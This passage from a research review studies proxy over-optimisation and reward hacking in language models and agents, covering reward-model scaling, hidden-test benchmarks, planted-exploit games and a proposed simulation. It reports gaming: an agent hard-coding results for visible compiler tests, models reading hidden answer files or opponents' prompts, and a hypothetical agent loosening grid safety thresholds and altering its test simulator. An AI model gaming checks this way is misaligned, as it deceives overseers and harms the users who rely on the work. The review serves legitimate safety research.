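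Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak, and setting R to zero gives the point where net harm begins.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL where net harm begins | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

If best-of-n peaks at 6 nats, for example, net harm begins at 24 nats, which would take about 70 billion samples per answer. On these curves, best-of-n can therefore produce a downturn in practice but hardly ever net harm. Gans's example reached net harm much sooner because its bad answer was fairly common.

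Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. Some changes to a language model increase the KL without affecting either score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn this result may depend on the training settings.

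Independent, normally distributed errors make the true value rise more slowly than the proxy, but they can't explain why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the slower rise to regressional failure and connect it with α. They think the fall, and so most of β, comes from extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy keeps giving higher scores to longer answers, even when they are too long to be useful.

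### Larger proxies and more data

As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. In the best-of-n formula, halving β with α fixed doubles the peak gold score and quadruples the KL at which the peak occurs.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no similarly clean rule for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Making four training passes over the same comparisons did not help, but making one pass over four times as many helped substantially.

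A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts what happens if developers replace the proxy during training, using fresh comparisons each time. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal rounds, and each round starts a new curve with the same α and β. Adding up the rounds gives

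R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. This assumes that the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, and it must fail for very short rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work by Wolf and colleagues that fits the prediction. In that work, repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but brought smaller gains each time.

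### A re-test with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing rule about how the amount of training data affects the gold score. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

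They explain the slow growth with a simple model, in which the gold scores of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. Even someone who knew the best of those 2M answers could not expect to gain more than about σ√(2 log 2M). Limiting the KL to K also limits the gain to σ√(2K), so allowing much more KL than log 2M is pointless. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The ceiling is lower if only some of the answers in the data are relevant to a new prompt.

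The theory explains the ceiling but not the downturn. The proof that one can come close to the ceiling uses the expected gold score, given all the comparisons, as the proxy. On average, this proxy is exactly right about whichever answer the optimiser picks, so optimising harder does no harm. The downturn must come from the way real reward models differ from this ideal, as it did for the Gaussian random functions.

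The exact shape of the rule is also uncertain. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell apart. The square root fitted better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. Aouad and colleagues also added noise that changed a third of the labels, and the trend remained. However, they only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed language model. They leave training the language model itself, and using human preferences, to future work.

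### Errors the gold model shares with its proxies

The main objection to this design is that the gold model is itself a fixed, learned model. Let H be an answer's value to people, S an error that the gold model and its proxies share, and E an error of the proxy alone. The gold score is then H + S and the proxy score is H + S + E. The experiment can detect E by comparing the two scores, but it can't detect S because both scores include it.

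Suppose all three parts are independent and normal with the same variance. Among answers with a proxy score 6 points above average, the gold score is on average 4 points higher and the value to people only 2. The experimenter would report a loss of 2 points and miss another 2. If S is heavy-tailed while H and E are normal, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that the value to people eventually falls back to its average while the gold score rises without limit, so the experimenter would report steady success during the decline.

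Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want. They also note that reward models tend to be correlated with one another. A proxy trained on human choices may therefore relate to human preferences differently from how the experiment's proxies relate to the gold model.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) encountered the problem in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts to train two kinds of smaller judges: direct judges, which give a verdict immediately, and reasoning judges, which write out their reasons first.

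On stories written by people, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did. But when the judges served as proxies for training language models, the direct judges led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, training with a reasoning judge that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time produced a better language model than training with a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal accuracy on test comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. These results count against that idea, though Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently.

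The gold judge is also a direct judge, and all the models are from the Qwen3 family, so the direct judges may have done well because they share the gold judge's errors. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the language model's best-rated stage opened with the same line, which few readers would welcome. Raychev and colleagues also had a different, larger judge compare stories from the two kinds of training. It preferred the stories from training with direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. That judge is also a Qwen3 model, so even a clear result would not have been fully independent.

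They propose comparing the gold judge with the untrained model it came from, on both human and optimised stories. If the two agree more as the stories become less ordinary, the gold judge is probably reverting to that model's preferences, which the proxies may share. A falling gold score is also ambiguous, because the optimised stories are unlike the ones used to train the gold judge, so the fall could reflect an error in the gold judge's scoring.

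Tasks with known answers avoid this difficulty. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy that rewards citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%. The proxy rewards length up to about 308 words, but responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so many ended before the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model learned not to answer or just ran out of room, and they suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit.

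### Visible and hidden tests

A programmer who asks an AI agent for a large program can rarely read everything it writes, and relies on tests instead. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, treat the tests that the agent can run as the proxy, and use tests it never sees to estimate the true objective. Their appendix contains an earlier study with two kinds of task:

- In 43 tasks, the agent speeds up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. It sees how fast the kernel runs alone. The hidden test puts the kernel into the training of a whole model and measures how fast that training runs.
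- In 10 tasks, the agent improves an algorithm for a problem such as scheduling or packing. It sees its score on a few test cases, and the hidden test uses the full set.

Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) worked on each task for 100 steps. The proxy improved without any real gain in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs. On the kernel tasks, the gap between success on the proxy and success on the hidden test grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

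Zhao and colleagues use the term reward hacking broadly, for all these cases. They count a kernel run whenever the kernel is faster alone but the full training is no faster, or fails. If an operation takes 1% of the training time, doubling its speed cuts that time by only 0.5%, which measurement noise can easily hide. The 73.8% therefore includes both runs where the kernel did net harm and runs where it made no difference.

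They also asked the agent to review its own work for signs of reward hacking. When it did so after every notable improvement in the proxy, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithm tasks. When reviews came at random, a 15% probability of review per step reduced the rate on kernel tasks, but probabilities of 10% and 20% did not. These uneven results suggest that chance played a large part.

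*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) gives some evidence in the other direction. It describes a line of agents that rewrote the software around their own model and were selected by a numeric grade. Later agents did less reward hacking on 38 kernel tests modelled on those of Zhao and colleagues. However, the agents were not selected on kernel tasks, so the result doesn't contradict the growing gap in runs that optimise the kernel score itself.

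SpecBench proper has 30 larger tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to a complete operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test may combine all three in one query. The written specification requires such combinations.

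Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the gap at the 90th percentile, which represents the worst cases, grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

### When a gap is evidence of over-optimisation

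Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways to raise a language model's score: training its weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. For all three, Wahi looks for over-optimisation by checking whether the proxy score rises while independently assessed quality falls. A gap between the two scores is not enough evidence, because a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant still ranks every option correctly, so best-of-n can't do harm. Wahi therefore recommends reporting the two scores separately, along with how much the gap has grown since the baseline.

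Reward hacking need not meet this standard, because a system can exploit a judge without getting worse at its task. In one of Wahi's examples, a change to a prompt made a system use the vocabulary that an automatic judge favoured. The share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at finding defects stayed the same.

One SpecBench run does meet the standard. The agent's task was to write a C compiler. One attempt produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another only recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure selected it because of its higher visible score.

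Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues concede that this agent was not deliberately cheating. Queries that combine features are also harder, so the agent may have been unable to write a better database. Showing over-optimisation would require an earlier version that did better on the hidden tests.

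Another of their cases shows why the baseline matters. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under human supervision, using a different set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The hidden score was lower mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues present this as reward hacking against the tests used during development, which contained no invalid programs. But nobody had optimised the compiler for SpecBench, so a gap of 14.5 points can exist before any optimisation for its visible tests.

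Showing the agents more tests did not reliably close the gap, which suggests that they lacked more than information. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged, the database's gap shrank from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points and several others hardly changed. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either, and the worst cases often got worse.

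### Planted exploits

Hidden tests show that something went wrong, but someone usually has to read the program to find out what. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the exploits themselves. They add a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle and give the player ordinary commands for listing, reading and writing files. Some of the files make cheating possible. The experimenters' software handles every command and automatically records whether the player uses a planted exploit.

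Twelve models played runs of three games in a row. The hack rate is the share of runs in which the model used an exploit at least once.

| Planted exploit | What counts as using it | Average hack rate | Highest hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Bug in the game | Exploiting a flaw in the game's code | 34.8% | 50% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
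| Opponent's instructions | Reading the opponent's prompt | 17.5% | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Opponent's input | Writing text into what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The average over all four exploits was 17.2%. In further experiments with up to five of the models, Roth and colleagues varied the conditions. Most models used the exploits more often when the games were harder. An explicit ban on hacking lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though two models cheated less. In runs of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

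The software records exactly what a model did but not why, so it counts opening the answer file as a hack even if the model was only exploring. It also misses any exploit that the experimenters did not plant.

### Do planted exploits predict unplanted ones?

Models also find exploits that nobody planted. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, reports that a small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. A stronger model copied less often but sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the slow ones unchanged. The paper suggests that reward hacking typically appears when a task is too hard for the model, because only hacked programs are then likely to earn any reward. This agrees with the effect of difficulty in the games and with the larger gaps that weaker models show in SpecBench. Planted exploits may therefore be a reasonable way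 to study which conditions encourage cheating.

Planted exploits are less promising for predicting which models will cheat. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another, and their figures support this. Across the twelve models, the hack rate for the hidden solution has a correlation of about 0.01 with the rate for the bug and about 0.2 with the rate for the opponent's instructions. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but the hidden solution in only 10%. Some of this is noise, since the bug appeared in only five games. Still, if a model's use of one planted exploit is such a weak predictor of its use of another, there is little reason to expect it to predict much about an exploit that nobody planted.

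A planted exploit also differs from most others in how a model finds it. A model only has to open the answer file, while the agent that stored the compiler's results had to come up with the idea and write 2,900 lines of code. A capable model might recognise a conveniently placed answer file as a test and leave it alone. A direct study would give the same models both kinds of task and compare their rankings. The published results for SpecBench and the games don't allow this comparison, because they have only one model in common, Kimi K2.5.

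Both designs also assume that the optimiser stays inside the environment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that had gone beyond the intended limits of a July evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how its scorer worked.

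## What the environments have in common and what a realistic one needs

The table compares the main cases so far.

| Case | Source of the proxy | Start of the search | Limit on the search | Error depends on region | Optimiser can affect the measurement | Someone revises the proxy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | Author builds in a flaw | Baseline distribution | Three options | Yes | No | No | Downturn, then net harm |
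| Random functions, error like the goal | Goal plus random error | Random points | Search method | No | No | No | Shortfall |
| Heavy-tailed, independent error | Goal plus random error | Baseline distribution | None | No | No | No | Downturn to the average |
| Error only among bad options | Goal plus random error | Baseline distribution | None | Yes | No | No | Downturn and net harm |
| Fixed budget | Some features of the goal | Any feasible state | Budget | Yes, through omitted features | No | Only as a remedy | Downturn, and net harm from a good start |
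| Random decision problems | Blend of two random rewards | Near-random behaviour | Rules of the problem | No pattern | No | Only as a remedy | True reward fell in 19% of cases |
| Nail factory | Planners pick a plausible count | Wasteful or already improved | Steel | Yes, once nails shrink | Only if a clerk reports the count | No | Downturn, net harm or both |
| Heart-rhythm drugs | Doctors with partial causal knowledge | Existing care | A few drugs and doses | Possibly, by drug | No | Yes | Net harm |
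| Simulators | Researchers write a plausible mistake | Random network or reference policy | Rules of the simulator | Yes | In the tomato world | In one method | True reward fell for five of nine proxies |
| Language model and gold model | Model learns from comparisons | Initial language model | Samples or training | Yes | No | In some experiments | Downturn |
| Programs and hidden tests | People write visible tests | Written specification | Number of steps | Yes, for combined features | No, but it can run the tests | No | Hidden scores below visible ones |

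In the artificial environments, net harm appears only where the proxy's error depends on which option the optimiser picks. The error may depend on whether the option is unfamiliar, has a low true value, or uses up resources needed by something the proxy leaves out. An error unrelated to the option makes the true value fall short of the proxy's estimate or, if the error is heavy-tailed, fall back to the average.

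None of the artificial environments has a chooser who reasons about causes and gets some of them wrong, and few let anyone change the proxy after a bad result. The drug trials have both features, but nobody can rerun them with one feature removed.

### Seven requirements

Whoever chooses the proxy should have partial causal knowledge, as the heart doctors did. This also answers Manheim's objection to picking proxies by correlation alone. An experimenter can draw a true causal network, delete some arrows from a copy, and have a program pick the measure that looks best in the copy. In a better but slower method, one person designs the environment and another writes the proxy from a manual with pages missing.

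The search should start from a state that people have already improved. In the nail factory, this could make the harm appear at the first step. But the start shouldn't be perfect, as the factories in Pakistan and India showed. To create such a start, the experimenter can run a search on the true objective and stop it early. The experimenter should also check how much better this start is than a random state, because if the two have about the same value, there is little for a bad optimiser to destroy.

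A realistic environment needs trade-offs because the fixed-budget model produces harm without any random error. The simplest way to include them is to make all components of the goal draw on one pool of hours or money. In some versions the pool should grow when the system does well, since a real company can reinvest its profits.

The proxy's error should grow in unfamiliar regions, as it does for the speed proxy when cars stop on the slip road. Training the proxy on records of ordinary operation is a better way to produce this than adding larger noise there by formula. The error is then larger where records are few, and the experimenter doesn't have to decide in advance which options the proxy will overrate.

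The optimiser also needs some way to act on the measurement. The tomato robot's sprinkler is one example, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more serious hypothetical one. A coding agent runs software for an energy grid, and its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. To allow this, an environment must make the reported number a separate variable that depends partly on the real quantity and partly on things the optimiser controls.

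People revised their methods after the heart trial, so the environment needs to include a way to detect and repair failures. A simulated reviewer can inspect a few outcomes at intervals, recognise some kinds of damage and change the proxy. Experimenters should be able to adjust the delay between inspections and the kinds of damage the reviewer recognises.

Finally, the experimenter needs a measure of the true objective that shares no errors with the proxy. The gold model doesn't qualify, because its proxies learn from its outputs. In a simulated network, the experimenter can calculate the true value exactly. The reviewer should have only a costly, partial test of that value, like the mortality trials in medicine, and the optimiser must never train on that test. Garrabrant worried about systems that model human approval partly because he wanted to save approval as a test set.

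### A proposed environment

The following design is our own proposal, and nobody has run it. It describes a repair workshop.

1. Good service has eight components, such as speed, safety and durability. Each component has five dials with ten positions, only one of which is right. A component's output is the square root of the weekly hours spent on it, halved for every wrong dial. The true value is the sum of the eight outputs.
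2. The workshop has 80 hours a week to divide among the components.
3. At the start, each component gets 10 hours and each dial has a 10% chance of being wrong. The average true value is then 19.6, compared with 25.3 if every dial is right and 1.3 if all the dials are in random positions.
4. The chooser knows about each component with probability 3/4 and puts every known component into the proxy.
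5. A small neural network estimates the output of these components. It learns from records of workshops whose dials are close to the starting positions.
6. Staff can also spend hours on false records. Each such hour adds 0.25 to the reported total and nothing to the true value.
7. Every 50 steps, a reviewer inspects two components at random. If one is missing from the proxy and has lost more than half its original output, the reviewer adds it.

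The optimiser changes one dial or moves one hour at a time and keeps each change that raises the proxy. The experimenter calculates the true value after every step.

If we leave out the estimation errors and the reviewer, we can work out the result by hand. The next table gives the true value at the highest possible proxy score. In the column for separate hours, each component keeps its own 10 hours and the optimiser can only turn dials.

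| Components the chooser overlooks | Separate hours | Shared hours | Shared hours and false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Two | 23.9 | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| Four | 22.4 | 17.9 | 8.0 |

When hours are shared, overlooked components get none. The value may still end above 19.6, because the optimiser also corrects the dials of the other components. Overlooking two components therefore causes no net harm, but overlooking four does. False records cause net harm even when the chooser overlooks nothing, because the optimiser leaves only four hours on each component. A fifth hour would add less than 0.25 to the component's output. False records do no damage if the staff who write them have separate hours.

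Every result in the table is a large improvement on a random start worth 1.3, so an experimenter who started there would see no net harm. Small differences between good starts matter too. With shared hours and no false records, about 11% of choosers overlook enough components to end below the average starting value of 19.6. If the chance of a wrong dial is 5% instead of 10%, the average start is worth 22.3, and 63% of choosers end below it. A simulation can't give a general rate of proxy failure unless we know how well optimised real systems are.

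The full experiment has six switches:

| Feature | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser's knowledge | Complete | Partial |
| Start | Random dials | Already improved |
| Hours | Separate | Shared |
| Proxy error | Same size everywhere | Learned from records |
| False records | Impossible | Possible |
| Reviewer | Absent | Present |

This gives 64 combinations. The experimenter generates 500 random workshops and runs every combination on the same 500, so that differences between combinations can't be due to which workshops were drawn. Each run yields a curve of true value against optimisation pressure, which shows any shortfall, downturn or net harm. Repeating the runs with best-of-n would show whether the results depend on local search.

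Testing one feature at a time would take less work but would be misleading, because false records are harmless when hours are separate, and shared hours are harmless when the chooser knows every component and the records are honest. The hand calculations predict some of the results and can expose mistakes in the code, but studying the learned errors and the reviewer's timing requires the simulation.

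Step 4 is the weakest part of the design because real people don't overlook things at random. A follow-up could give volunteers an incomplete manual for the workshop and ask them to choose a measure. Their mistakes would replace the invented probability of 3/4, at least for people new to the job.

### When users revise the specification

In the 2019 discussion of Garrabrant's rocket example, one participant doubted that anyone would keep using a bad specification. After a few tries without an acceptable design, the user would conclude that the specification was wrong or incomplete, study the outputs, correct the fault and try again. This is a fair criticism of most environments in the first table, where the proxy stays the same however bad the results get.

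In his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth agrees that people in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it, and that this usually succeeds. He expects the same for AI as long as people can see the problems.

Revision works best when damage appears quickly, the reviewer can recognise it, and one correction covers many similar cases. The reviewer in the workshop can recognise a neglected component. With shared hours and honest records, enough reviews would bring the true value back to 25.3 whatever the chooser overlooked, but with false records the same reviews bring it only to 16.0. The reported total is then 28, which is above the maximum for honest work, and a reviewer who doesn't know that maximum would think the workshop was doing better than ever.

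How much review helps also depends on optimisation pressure. Suppose a reviewer rejects every option that looks bad, and about one in ten bad options looks good. The percentages below are invented.

| Options with top proxy scores | Good | Visibly bad | Bad but look good | Bad share after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light pressure | 60% | 36% | 4% | 6% |
| Heavy pressure | 1% | 90% | 9% | 90% |

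Under light pressure, review reduces the share of bad options from 40% to 6%. Under heavy pressure, it reduces the share only from 99% to 90%, although in both cases the reviewer no longer sees any failures. Review under heavy pressure has mainly selected for failures that are harder to see. Finding them requires a separate test of the true objective, such as the heart trial's count of deaths.

The reviewer's approval can also become the target. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that continual training on human feedback amounts to maximising human approval over the long term. They consider such methods promising but not a complete solution. In the workshop, an optimiser that learned from the reviewer's corrections might keep every component just above half its original output.

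Marklund and colleagues add that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they know about it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove a lower bound on the information a designer must supply for a fixed objective to be safe:

bits needed ≥ D / p.

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The outcome used is the one for which this average is highest. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. In the first, the probability of yes is the lowest acceptable value. In the second, it is slightly above the value that results from optimising an unrelated goal. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

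That is a small file, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that in practice, describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes. They also suggest that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes, because most would turn out to be unattainable.

The bound assumes that nothing about the value of one outcome can be inferred from the value of another. This is a strong assumption because a user who corrects one fault usually rules out many similar ones. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes form groups of equal value, and argue that the number of groups needed would still be huge. But both versions apply to an objective that the designer fixes in advance. Neither establishes when continual updating would avert a catastrophe, so the theorem doesn't refute the objection from 2019.

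The post *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* asks whether developers could start from a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does. It still says that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and probably fail.

### Realism and intelligibility

Each added feature makes an environment harder to understand. Kovarik and colleagues examine this problem for an extreme claim, that virtually any goal, pursued far enough, would lead to human extinction. They ask what a model must contain to help evaluate one particular argument for the claim, and take no position on whether the claim is true.

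They explain the method with a dispute about a rocket aimed at the Moon. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle this, however accurate it is in other respects, while a crude model with a moving Moon might. For the argument about extinction, they list these conditions:

- Things people care about, such as happiness or harm, can't be basic elements of the environment. A model with two actions called "help" and "harm" fails.
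- The agent can change or dismantle almost any part of the environment.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has some way around restrictions. It might act through other agents or copies of itself, attack a restriction that is part of the environment, or exploit effects its designer didn't know about.
- The model's designers tried to make it reasonably accurate for the question at hand. The rules of chess are a good model of a chess game but not of a medieval war.

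The workshop partly meets the condition about restrictions, because the records are part of the environment and the chooser doesn't know about every component. It doesn't meet most of the other conditions. Its components are basic elements, and no dial can destroy the building. It could help explain when a proxy causes net harm, but it couldn't show whether an AI would cause extinction.

For a rigorous proof, the model must also be simple enough for experts to find a strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. Some variants of poker are that simple. Kovarik and colleagues think each of their other conditions makes this harder, and none of the example environments in their comparison is simple enough. A model too complex for proofs can still be useful for experiments. But experiments on this question may require increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the claim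 were true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger might be real but undetectable with current scientific methods.

This conclusion is tentative, because they don't prove that an informative model must be too complex. They also suggest avoiding the complexity by splitting the question into independent parts and studying each in a manageable model. This works only if the parts don't interact, and finding that out requires at least one model that contains them together. In the workshop, for example, one team could study false records with separate hours, while another studied shared hours with honest records and a fully informed chooser. Both would report the maximum of 25.3, although false records and shared hours together reduce the value to 16.0.

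There is still a strong case for simple models. The result for Gaussian random functions covers every search method that uses only the proxy, which could not be established by running simulations, however many. One small counterexample, such as Gans's three answers, is enough to refute the claim that a highly correlated proxy is always safe. When a proxy fails in a simple model, we can also find out why. The four hours per component in the workshop follow from one line of algebra, while a fall in the true reward in a large simulator may take days to explain.

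Simple models are less suited to estimating how often something happens. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models a world with finitely many states, each worth between 0 and 1 to people. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a certain fraction of states. If people don't value all states equally and consider none perfect, some proxy that leads to the worst state will satisfy this guarantee unless the guarantee allows no errors.

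One example is a railway junction with two switches. The best state, in which both trains go straight, is worth 0.9. The states in which one train turns are worth 0.7 and 0.4, and a crash is worth 0. An agent could agree with people about the first three states but value the crash at 1, and so prefer it to the others. With 20 switches there would be over a million states, and one wrong value could be enough to make the agent prefer a bad state.

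The theorem proves that such a proxy exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Suppose one of the four states, chosen at random, gets a random wrong value. The agent then prefers the crash only if the error affects the crash state (a 25% chance) and the new value is above 0.9 (a 10% chance), so the probability is 2.5%.

### How bad an outcome must be

Net harm includes everything from a trivial loss to a disaster. Cross and colleagues measure severity by a number η, calling a proxy η-catastrophic if unlimited optimisation brings the true value to η or below for every optimiser and every initial distribution. The definition doesn't compare the result with the present, so at the junction, a proxy that leads to the state worth 0.4 gets the same rating whether the trains would otherwise have crashed or gone straight.

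Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use two reference points instead. The *baseline value* is what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

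Any outcome below the baseline is detrimental, but minor harm, such as a robot knocking over a vase, is hardly catastrophic. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. Marklund and colleagues reject the worst possible outcome as a reference point because they are concerned with agents that cause damage as a by-product, not with malicious ones. They also reject the best possible outcome, because an agent can fall short of it and still be useful.

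The orthogonal value is defined as the value of the course of events described by the shortest computer program that uses no information about people's preferences. In the building game Minecraft, a very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with nothing but air. Neither world contains the city the player spent months building. A random world is also very unlikely to contain a city the player would hate, so it is far better than the worst case.

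They also calculate both values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares. The designer wants to be near one square and far from another, and people have already moved the system fairly close to the desired square. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from staying at the current position and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make.

Because of the second part of the baseline, the definition counts lost progress in the same way as damage. An agent that stays at the present position forever gets 4.1, which we calculate is 0.47-catastrophic, although it has destroyed nothing. Counting lost progress is reasonable if the agent really prevents people from improving things, but it makes the word "catastrophic" misleading for moderate values of η, because such an outcome may not be a net harm.

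The scale also works badly in small worlds. At the junction, a state chosen at random is worth 0.5 on average. If the trains now go straight and we use this average as the orthogonal value, the state worth 0.4 counts as fully catastrophic, just like the crash. Marklund and colleagues concede that even on their grid it isn't clear why a drop to the orthogonal value should count as a catastrophe. Their definition makes intuitive sense only where good states are rare and people have worked hard to reach one.

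The workshop was designed with such a gap. If we use the average start of 19.6 as the baseline and the average value of random dials, 1.3, as the orthogonal value, the results with shared hours span a wide range:

| Chooser and records | True value | Largest η that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks two components, honest records | 21.9 | None, since the value rose |
| Overlooks four components, honest records | 17.9 | 0.09 |
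| Overlooks nothing, false records | 16.0 | 0.20 |
| Overlooks two components, false records | 12.0 | 0.41 |
| Overlooks four components, false records | 8.0 | 0.63 |

A count of net harms would treat the last four rows alike. Marklund and colleagues don't say how large η must be before a loss matters, and the threshold probably differs between a repair workshop and an energy grid. An experimenter can avoid choosing one by reporting the size of the loss in every run.
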